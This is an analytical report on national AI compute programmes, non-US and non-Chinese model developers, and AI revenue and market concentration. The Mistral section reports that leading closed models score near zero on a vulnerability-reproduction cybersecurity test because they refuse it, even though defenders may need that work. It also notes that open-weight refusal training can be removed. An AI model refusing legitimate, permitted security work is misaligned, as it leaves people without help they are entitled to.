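| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million | 5,448 | University of Bristol | Nvidia | Mainly researchers |

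India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the price when approved users rent them. The figure of 38,000 processors is the number companies had agreed to offer by late 2025, not the number in use. The $1.25 billion also covers models, data and worker training, and less than half of it is for computing.

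Japan also leaves ownership to private companies. In April 2024 its economy ministry offered five domestic companies up to ¥72.5 billion in subsidies, most of which went to the cloud company Sakura Internet. This approach could strengthen local competitors to Amazon and Microsoft, whereas a public supercomputer like Isambard-AI mostly gives researchers computing power they could not afford to rent.

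### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC JU. It oversees 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also give start-ups and small companies free support. EuroHPC JU puts the investment at €2.6 billion across 16 countries. The most powerful of these supercomputers, Germany's JUPITER, ranked among the world's ten fastest in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But that ranking uses a test of high-precision scientific arithmetic, and AI labs rarely submit their machines for it.

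The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven, which together would more than double the bloc's AI computing power, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Open Future reported in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each. All seven would have at least 600,000 chips in total.

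About €10 billion of the €30 billion headline figure is supposed to come from the EU and its member states, and €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states have to match it. A further €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction directly. The EU can promise to spend up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must promise at least as much. If the equipment costs €3 billion and each side promises 17%, the operator has guaranteed sales of €1.02 billion. It must first raise the whole €3 billion, then recover the other €1.98 billion from other customers.

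The budget also looks small for 600,000 chips, which would cost $45 billion at the $75,000 per chip implied for Stargate UAE. The planned €30 billion, or $34 billion (DW, 2026), would be enough for about 450,000. Bidders might pay less by using existing buildings or cheaper chips. Otherwise the programme will need more private money than the EU has announced, or fewer sites.

Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no offers. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reported that Nokia, Telia and three other companies were still forming a group in mid-November to bid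 for a Nordic-Baltic site.

Government budgets seem to be the bigger problem. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of the tender's two parts again, to 4 February 2027, so that countries could finish approving their contributions. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists 18 member states in the joint purchase, and each has its own budget process. The original plan, in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), was to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. With a 12-week delay to the bids, many of the chips are unlikely to be working before late 2028.

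It is also unclear who will use them. Bidders must show that they have customers, and the tender lets hyperscalers be the main ones at first. Those companies' services may be exempt from the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must plan to attract more European ones over time, but Open Future points out that the EU could still end up supporting the companies whose dominance it wants to reduce. Owners of Europe's commercial data centres already often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner.

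### Stargate UAE and Humain

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. EnterpriseAM reported that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site and Nvidia would supply the chips. Epoch AI thinks that G42 will probably own the chips and that OpenAI will use them. The site therefore adds to the Emirates' computing power if you count by location or ownership, but to OpenAI's if you count by use.

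The Emirati government expects other benefits. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has promised enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. But those agencies would use AI from OpenAI or another foreign developer unless G42 or a local lab gets a large share of the chips for its own training. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

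Stargate UAE is running late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a promise to have the first 200 megawatts ready by the end of September. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that in early December the builders had finished two buildings and were only starting the testing that comes before a data centre opens. In late November Epoch AI still put the site's computing power at zero, though its latest satellite image was a year old. It expects 253,000 H100e from the first 200 megawatts and about 2 million from the full gigawatt in early 2028.

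Limits on chip exports could slow the later stages. Epoch AI cites reported agreements that would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were Blackwell chips, they would provide about 250,000 H100e, almost exactly what the first 200 megawatts would hold. To finish by early 2028, the partners would need much more powerful chips, a larger allowance or both.

The war with Iran has added the risk of physical attack. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Domestic data centres can protect a country from a foreign company cutting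 off its service, but they are still exposed to attacks on the country.

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has a similar plan. In May 2025 Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 Blackwell chips to the company. That November the American government approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain and G42, and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. The full 35,000 would give Humain the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s, but the approval doesn't show how many chips have arrived. Because of the xAI deal, a large part of Saudi Arabia's new computing power could go to an American lab.

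### How the machines compare with OpenAI's

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵, so each counts as about 2.5 H100e. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud therefore has roughly

4,000 × 2.5 = 10,000 H100e

At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips (H100e), 174 times as much as a national programme with 10,000 H100e. Its computing power had roughly quadrupled over the year, so on average it added 10,000 H100e every three days.

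JUPITER, Isambard-AI, Abu Dhabi's cloud and the Indian processors together come to about 77,000 H100e, if each Indian processor counts as one H100. That is less than 5% of OpenAI's total. Adding Europe's smaller machines, which this figure leaves out, would not raise that share much.

You can also compare the machines by how long each would need to train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for training does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. If the whole machine did nothing else, the times would be:

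| Machine | H100e | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | Time to train a model like Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% | 6.7 years |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | 10,000 | 0.6% | 3.6 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% | 18 months |
| One 75,000-chip gigafactory with Blackwell chips (planned) | 187,500 | 11% | 10 weeks |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts (planned) | 253,000 | 15% | 7.5 weeks |

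The existing machines are much too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A gigafactory would be big enough to train a model like Grok-3, but Grok-3 will be more than three years old by late 2028. All seven gigafactories together, with 600,000 Blackwell chips, would have about 1.5 million H100e, slightly less than OpenAI alone used in 2025. Newer chips would raise that figure, but OpenAI will have newer chips too.

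Public machines also have to serve many users. EuroHPC JU offers its systems to researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe. A much smaller $4.2 million project at the University of Cape Town aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. Sharing machines this way is sensible if the goal is to spread access. But to produce a frontier developer, a government would probably have to give one lab most of a very large machine for months at a time and turn other users away.

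### How independent are the projects?

More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. So about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects, and its true share is probably higher, because some entries don't list the chips. The other chip designers CNAS names (AMD, Intel and Cerebras) are also American.

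Europe's gigafactories are likely to follow the same pattern. The tender allows hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", and part of the purchase may go to European start-ups. But the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to ensure bidders can get chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in the June data, and such projects make up about half of those added since January. This is weak evidence that governments are relying less on foreign companies, because a project can depend on foreign technology without disclosing a foreign partner. CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, yet its developer trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Under CNAS's own rules, Nvidia should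 probably appear as a partner. The entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish AI factory, lists only Spanish and EU partners and doesn't specify the chips.

CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to avoid American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

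That seems right about where the chips come from, but a chip supplier has less immediate power over a customer than a cloud company or a lab, which can end access within a day. A country that owns its chips and has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using both even if its suppliers stop selling to it. It would go without software updates and spare parts, and its chips would fall behind within a few years, but it would have that time to find another supplier.

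CNAS (2026) describes many countries as hedging against the possibility that the United States will change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. According to Chatham House, even American allies are increasingly concerned about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities compel US-based companies to hand over data, including data they store abroad.

Who can gain access to a national computing system's data depends much more on its operator than on its chip supplier. Oracle runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, so American authorities could demand data from the company even though the servers are in the emirate, unless the customer alone holds the encryption keys. A German research centre runs JUPITER, and Nvidia, which made the chips, doesn't hold the users' data. Both systems depend on Nvidia, but JUPITER gives its government more control.

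Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory if each parameter took up half a byte. Sixteen Blackwell chips have roughly twice that, which leaves room for users' conversations. Abu Dhabi's 4,000 chips could run about 250 copies of the model at once, each serving many people. They would need more than three years to train Grok-3, but they are enough to give a government a serious alternative to a foreign AI service.

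The case for domestic control is therefore strongest for confidential or essential work that an open-weight model can do well. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses a model from a national project to translate confidential documents. The case is much weaker for work that needs the best model available, which a country usually can't download. It also depends on other developers continuing to publish good models. If they stopped, a country that wanted a better model than it already had would have to train its own or pay a foreign lab again.

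## Model developers outside the United States and China

No developer outside the United States and China is at the frontier. The closest is probably Mistral, in Paris. Its largest model scored 26 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index in early December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese models scored 47. Even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 in October.

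Mistral used to be much closer to the frontier. In March 2024 it was one of only six developers on Epoch AI's list with a model trained using more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Mistral

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Asplund's *$100B sovereign AI boom* puts its annualised revenue at $400 million in January 2026, 20 times the figure a year earlier. That was about a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue in November 2025.

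Mistral became known for publishing open models. It now mainly sells private installations, and help running them, to European industrial companies and governments. Politics has helped sales. According to Asplund, Mistral said its business tripled in the first 100 days of Donald Trump's second term.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which have mostly rented their computing power, Mistral trains models in its own data centres. In June 2025 it announced a site south of Paris for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. In August 2026 it announced more infrastructure in Europe and a service that processes customers' requests within their own region.

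Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, on 4,000 of these chips over about two months, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Together the chips equal about 10,000 H100s. If they had all run for 60 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

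Large 4 is still a big improvement for Mistral, whose earlier Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the current index, version 5. A preview of Large 4 released on 6 October scored 38 on the easier version then in use. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher. The preview scores 25 on version 5. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights on 29 October, and this raised its overall score by one point.

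The extra training helped much more with programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the score rose from 28% to 41%, one point above Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. That claim was out of date six days later, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 67%. Mistral also described Large 4 as the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). By 1 December that claim was out of date too, because Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, with 31 points, was available with open weights.

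Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a cybersecurity test that involves reproducing a software vulnerability and then patching it. But Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse to do it. A company defending its own software may well prefer a model that doesn't refuse. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train that behaviour away.

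Large 4 doesn't compete well on price either. An average task on the index costs $2.06 with Large 4 and $1.01 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 57. Large 4 is cheaper per token. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, which the OECD's formula combines into a price of $1.05, compared with $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Large 4 probably uses more tokens per task, or gets less benefit from the discount for text it has already processed. Mistral has reduced the cost per task from $4.21 in the preview.

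Many of Mistral's customers care more about control. They can download, modify and use Large 4 commercially, so a bank can run the model on its own computers. A company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate licence, which prevents cloud companies from undercutting Mistral by selling access to the model.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, also sells to companies and governments that want to keep their data private. Asplund puts its annualised revenue at $240 million in early 2026, nearly four times what it was a year earlier. He describes both Cohere's and Mistral's models as competitive with those of the American frontier labs for business use.

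That may be true of simple, frequent jobs such as searching a company's documents. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Cohere's Command A+ as the second-quickest model to start answering, at 0.41 seconds. It seems less likely for demanding office work, at least for Mistral, whose Large 4 scores 26 on the index, a quarter of which is knowledge work.

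Germany's Aleph Alpha set out to be a European rival to OpenAI. It trained a family of language models called Luminous and announced more than $500 million of backing in November 2023. Within a year its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough to build a business on. The company stopped trying to match the leading models and turned to helping customers use AI, including models from other developers. In April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they would merge.

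The merger leaves one fewer independent AI company in Europe, but it hardly changes the number of model developers, because Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing as one. It also shows how a developer can fail commercially without running out of money, since customers who could download a better model for free had little reason to pay for Luminous.

### How South Korea chooses its national models

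South Korea's government makes developers compete for its support. It began a contest in June 2025 to develop models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate teams in stages.

Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained themselves, but Naver's reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Motif Technologies, a start-up, then won the vacant place but lost it in August.

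At the August stage, benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert reviews 35 and user ratings 25, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The ministry published the full results after Motif objected, and the table takes them from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The last column, from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), shows scores on the version of the Intelligence Index in use that month.

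| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Intelligence Index, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif (eliminated) | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

Motif came last even though it had the most capable model. To overtake LG and avoid elimination, it would have needed benchmarks to count for about 55 of the 100 points, with the balance between experts and users unchanged. The ministry explained that Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Choosing on those grounds is odd when the model is supposed to rival the world's best, though it would be reasonable for a model meant for government offices.

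All four fell well short of the 95% target. The leading model scored about 60 points that summer, so meeting the target would have required about 57. Motif reached just under 80% of the leader's score and SK Telecom less than 60%.

The state's help is modest. The ministry promised the three remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from around 768. Even if each team gets that many, the three together would have less than 0.5% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

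### What it took to train A.X K1

SK Telecom disclosed how it trained its previous model, A.X K1, which makes the model an unusually clear example of the scale of these projects. According to CNAS, A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for any one token, because it sends each token through only a few of its 192 specialised sub-networks. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens.

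The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware figures support this estimate. SK Telecom used its own Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536. If it averaged 1,280 chips, the estimate implies that each performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a quarter of an H200's peak speed at 16-bit precision and an eighth of its peak at the 8-bit precision SK Telecom used, which is low but believable for a run of this kind.

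Grok-3 took about 230 times as much compute. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, could in theory have performed all of A.X K1's training in 47 minutes:

2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.74 million × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 2,800 seconds

Nobody could do this in practice, because OpenAI's chips are in many places and most are in use for other work. The table uses the same idealised method to compare A.X K1 with other models. The figure for Large 4 is the estimate from its chips, since the number of training tokens isn't public.

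| Model | Developer's country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Time on all of OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 47 minutes |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 hours |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 hours |
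| Mistral Large 4 | France | 49 billion | – | up to 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 hours |
| Grok-3 (2025) | United States | – | – | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 8 days |

Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's quality. Falcon 180B was trained with about twice as much compute as A.X K1, but it is more than two years older, and developers have since learned to train much better models with the same amount of compute.

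### Switzerland, Abu Dhabi and India

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages. Its main distinction is its openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss consortium released the weights, the data and the training code, whereas none of the sixteen notable open releases it compared came with a full account of its data. A government can therefore check what Apertus was trained on, including whether the text contained personal or copyrighted material, but can only test the finished model in the case of Large 4 or Kimi K3.

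Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was the largest open-weight language model. Since then the institute has mostly built smaller models. The largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, which makes it cheap to run but not competitive with the leading models.

In May 2025, India's Sarvam AI released a model for Indian languages built on one of Mistral's, and critics asked why a company with government support was adapting a French model. Sarvam then trained its own models, including one with 105 billion parameters. Asplund reports that the IndiaAI Mission supports this work, but that important government services still run on Amazon's cloud.

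### Adapting a model or training one from scratch

Sarvam's first approach, adapting an existing model, is the more common one. The developer downloads weights that somebody else has trained, continues the training on local text, such as court rulings or regional newspapers, and then fine-tunes the result on examples of good answers. A developer that trains from scratch starts with random parameters and has to pay for the whole process, from collecting trillions of tokens to the last experiment.

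Suppose a government adapts a 70-billion-parameter model using 100 billion tokens of local text:

6 × 70 billion × 100 billion ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train A.X K1. If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each, it would cost about $60,000, compared with $2.8 million for A.X K1. The real difference is larger, because the government also avoids most of the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

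An adapted model inherits many of its base model's limits. It is rarely much more capable overall, and its new owner usually can't find out what data the original developer trained the base on. It also tends to keep the base model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the original developer designed the tokenizer mainly for English, a sentence in Korean or Hindi takes more tokens and therefore costs more to process. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch, so it could choose its own token vocabulary.

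CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects outside the United States and China. Fourteen of the 25 that disclose a base model use Meta's Llama. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba are the next most common. Another 21 projects train smaller models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

Meta can't take back weights that governments have already downloaded, so the greater risk is that their base model becomes outdated. Meta has moved from Llama to its Muse models. A government that adapted Llama will eventually have to redo that work on a newer model, and the best candidates are now mostly Chinese.

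### What these developers add

These developers give some customers something the frontier labs don't. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It does so under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. An American lab would have little reason to do the same. According to Nolan, Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed models.

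But a business can get privacy and continued access from any good open-weight model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is much more capable than Mistral's Large 4, and the American model Inkling 2 Small scores higher than Large 4 and costs less per task. Mistral's advantage is greatest with customers who want to avoid both countries, or who want a European company to install and support the model. That support has some value, because developers find open models harder to deploy. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, they got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools rather than weak models.

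Koreans are having the same argument about their national project. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thinks industry needs models that suit each field's cost, speed and security requirements, and that these don't all have to be "a massive frontier model" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that companies and public bodies would keep using the national model if a Korean frontier model existed. Bae is probably right about routine work, where a modest model is often good enough. Lee is more convincing about software security and scientific research, where the gap between models is widest.

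The government has decided to try both. It will choose two winners of the existing contest in February 2027 and start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The whole sum would buy about 47,000 Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them, at the $75,000 per chip implied for Stargate UAE. Those chips could train a model like Grok-3 in about four months. That would be by far the largest training run outside the United States and China in the table above, but Anthropic spent $3.5 billion on computing power in about a month of the third quarter of 2026.

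## Revenue, usage and prices

OpenAI and Anthropic collect most of the money that customers spend on AI models, and together they earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading developers. Usage is more spread out, at least among programmers who can switch easily. Eight of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

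### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn

Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock-market listing. OpenAI is private, so its figures are the ones it gave investors, which The Information first reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

| Revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
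| OpenAI | about $3.8 billion | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the two | 27% | 63% | 63% |

Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's within a year, but then stopped growing faster than OpenAI's. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, while OpenAI grew by nearly 50%. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic therefore probably grew more by attracting new spending than by taking OpenAI's customers.

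The two companies count revenue differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. This inflates Anthropic's figure, but probably not by enough to change which company is ahead. If every one of Anthropic's sales had gone through a cloud company that kept 30%, its revenue for the quarter would still have been $11.9 billion, more than OpenAI's.

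Google is the most important company missing from the table. It earns money from its Gemini models through subscriptions, cloud contracts and search advertising, so Gemini's revenue is hard to isolate. Epoch AI has estimated it by comparing Gemini's web and app traffic with that of ChatGPT and Claude. This method works reasonably well for chat subscriptions, but it would miss revenue from, for example, a bank that uses Gemini inside its own software.

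### What Anthropic owes

Neither company is securely profitable, despite high revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Excluding share-based pay and charges for a charitable programme, its operating margin was 15%. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

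The price difference between short and long contracts favours large developers, because a supplier is more likely to sign a multi-year deal with a customer it expects to survive. But these deals are also a risk for the developer. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power.

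Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money. If demand fell, it would still have to pay for the chips it has committed to, so it would gain from any sale that covered the remaining cost of running them. A slump could therefore start a price war that smaller developers might not survive.

### How Chinese developers make money

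In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading developers together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张) gives the underlying figures, which are annualised (recent revenue extended to a full year).

| Developer | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
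| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Rhodium Group's September study, *Examining China's AI Financing*, supports the comparison. Rhodium Group put the revenue of the same six firms and the video company Kuaishou at $10.7 billion, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The two estimates are identical for ByteDance and Alibaba, so they probably share some sources.

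The Chinese firms have five ways of making money from AI.

Consumer apps have many users but bring in little profit. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT users. The difference in price is bigger, with MiniMax's video service starting at about 55 yuan ($8) a month and ChatGPT Plus at $20. MiniMax kept only 4.7% of its app revenue after the direct costs of providing the service (its gross margin).

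The second source of revenue is access to models through an API, which lets a customer's software call a model. Publishing a model's weights can reduce the developer's API sales, because other companies can host the same model and charge less. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and published its weights on 26 August. A day later, twelve other companies were selling it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's usage had fallen from 88% to 22%. Total usage of the model rose by 17%, but the number of tokens Z.ai sold per day fell by 70%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

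Custom systems for companies and governments are more profitable. In 2025 they earned Z.ai a gross margin of about 49% and made up nearly three-quarters of its revenue. But each installation needs its own engineers, which limits growth, and Z.ai has moved towards selling API access. Custom systems fell to 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Licence fees are a newer idea. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earn from K3. It may struggle to enforce these terms, partly because nobody knows whether copyright protects model weights.

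The fifth source is indirect. Alibaba's models attract customers to its cloud business, which had revenue of $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. ByteDance's video model makes short dramas cheap to produce, and the producers then advertise on ByteDance's apps. Alibaba and ByteDance can profit from models that earn little directly, but Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business.

ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures in the table mainly cover model access, so the 10% comparison leaves out much of this indirect income. It fairly measures how much customers pay Chinese firms for models, but it understates what the models are worth to their owners. The gap may also be shrinking. Rhodium Group found that Z.ai's annualised revenue grew roughly 20-fold between January and August 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total grew 3.5-fold.

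### Two sellers instead of one

A rough Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) shows how revenue concentration has changed. Figures from You and Bye imply annualised revenue of about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $1 billion for Anthropic at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that companies other than these two and Google each earned less than $100 million from their models in 2024. The first row of the table gives a range, from no other sellers to six with $100 million each. The second row uses the eight developers listed above.

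| Market | Largest seller's share | Two largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers, start of 2025, without Google | 77–85% (OpenAI) | 92–100% | 6,200–7,400 |
| Model developers, August 2026, without Google | 56% (Anthropic) | 91% | 4,350 |
| The same, if Google earned as much as OpenAI | 42% (Anthropic) | 67% | 3,060 |
| All generative AI, August 2026 | 33% (Anthropic) | 53% | at least 1,460 |

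The HHI fell by at least 30% in about a year and a half, but the share of the two largest sellers hardly changed. Most of the fall came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and then overtaking it. The market went from one dominant seller to two, which gives customers a real alternative but doesn't amount to fragmentation.

These numbers are uncertain because they leave out Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere, and because Anthropic's accounting inflates its share. The accounting matters much less than the missing sellers, since reducing Anthropic's revenue to $50 billion would lower the August HHI only to about 4,050. Even if Google earned as much as OpenAI, the HHI would be far above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration.

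The last row uses a total of nearly $200 billion, which You and Bye cite from the research firm Exponential View. The total includes companies that build applications on other developers' models. The HHI is a minimum because the sizes of the other sellers are unknown. This wider market looks more competitive, but many of its companies depend on OpenAI or Anthropic as suppliers.

### Usage is moving to cheaper models

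Chinese developers have a much larger share of usage on OpenRouter than of revenue. Their share of tokens rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the investment firm Evli. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Price explains much of the difference between usage and revenue. An essay in Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. The other 88% of tokens account for the other half, so customers pay about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models:

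88 ÷ 12 ≈ 7.3

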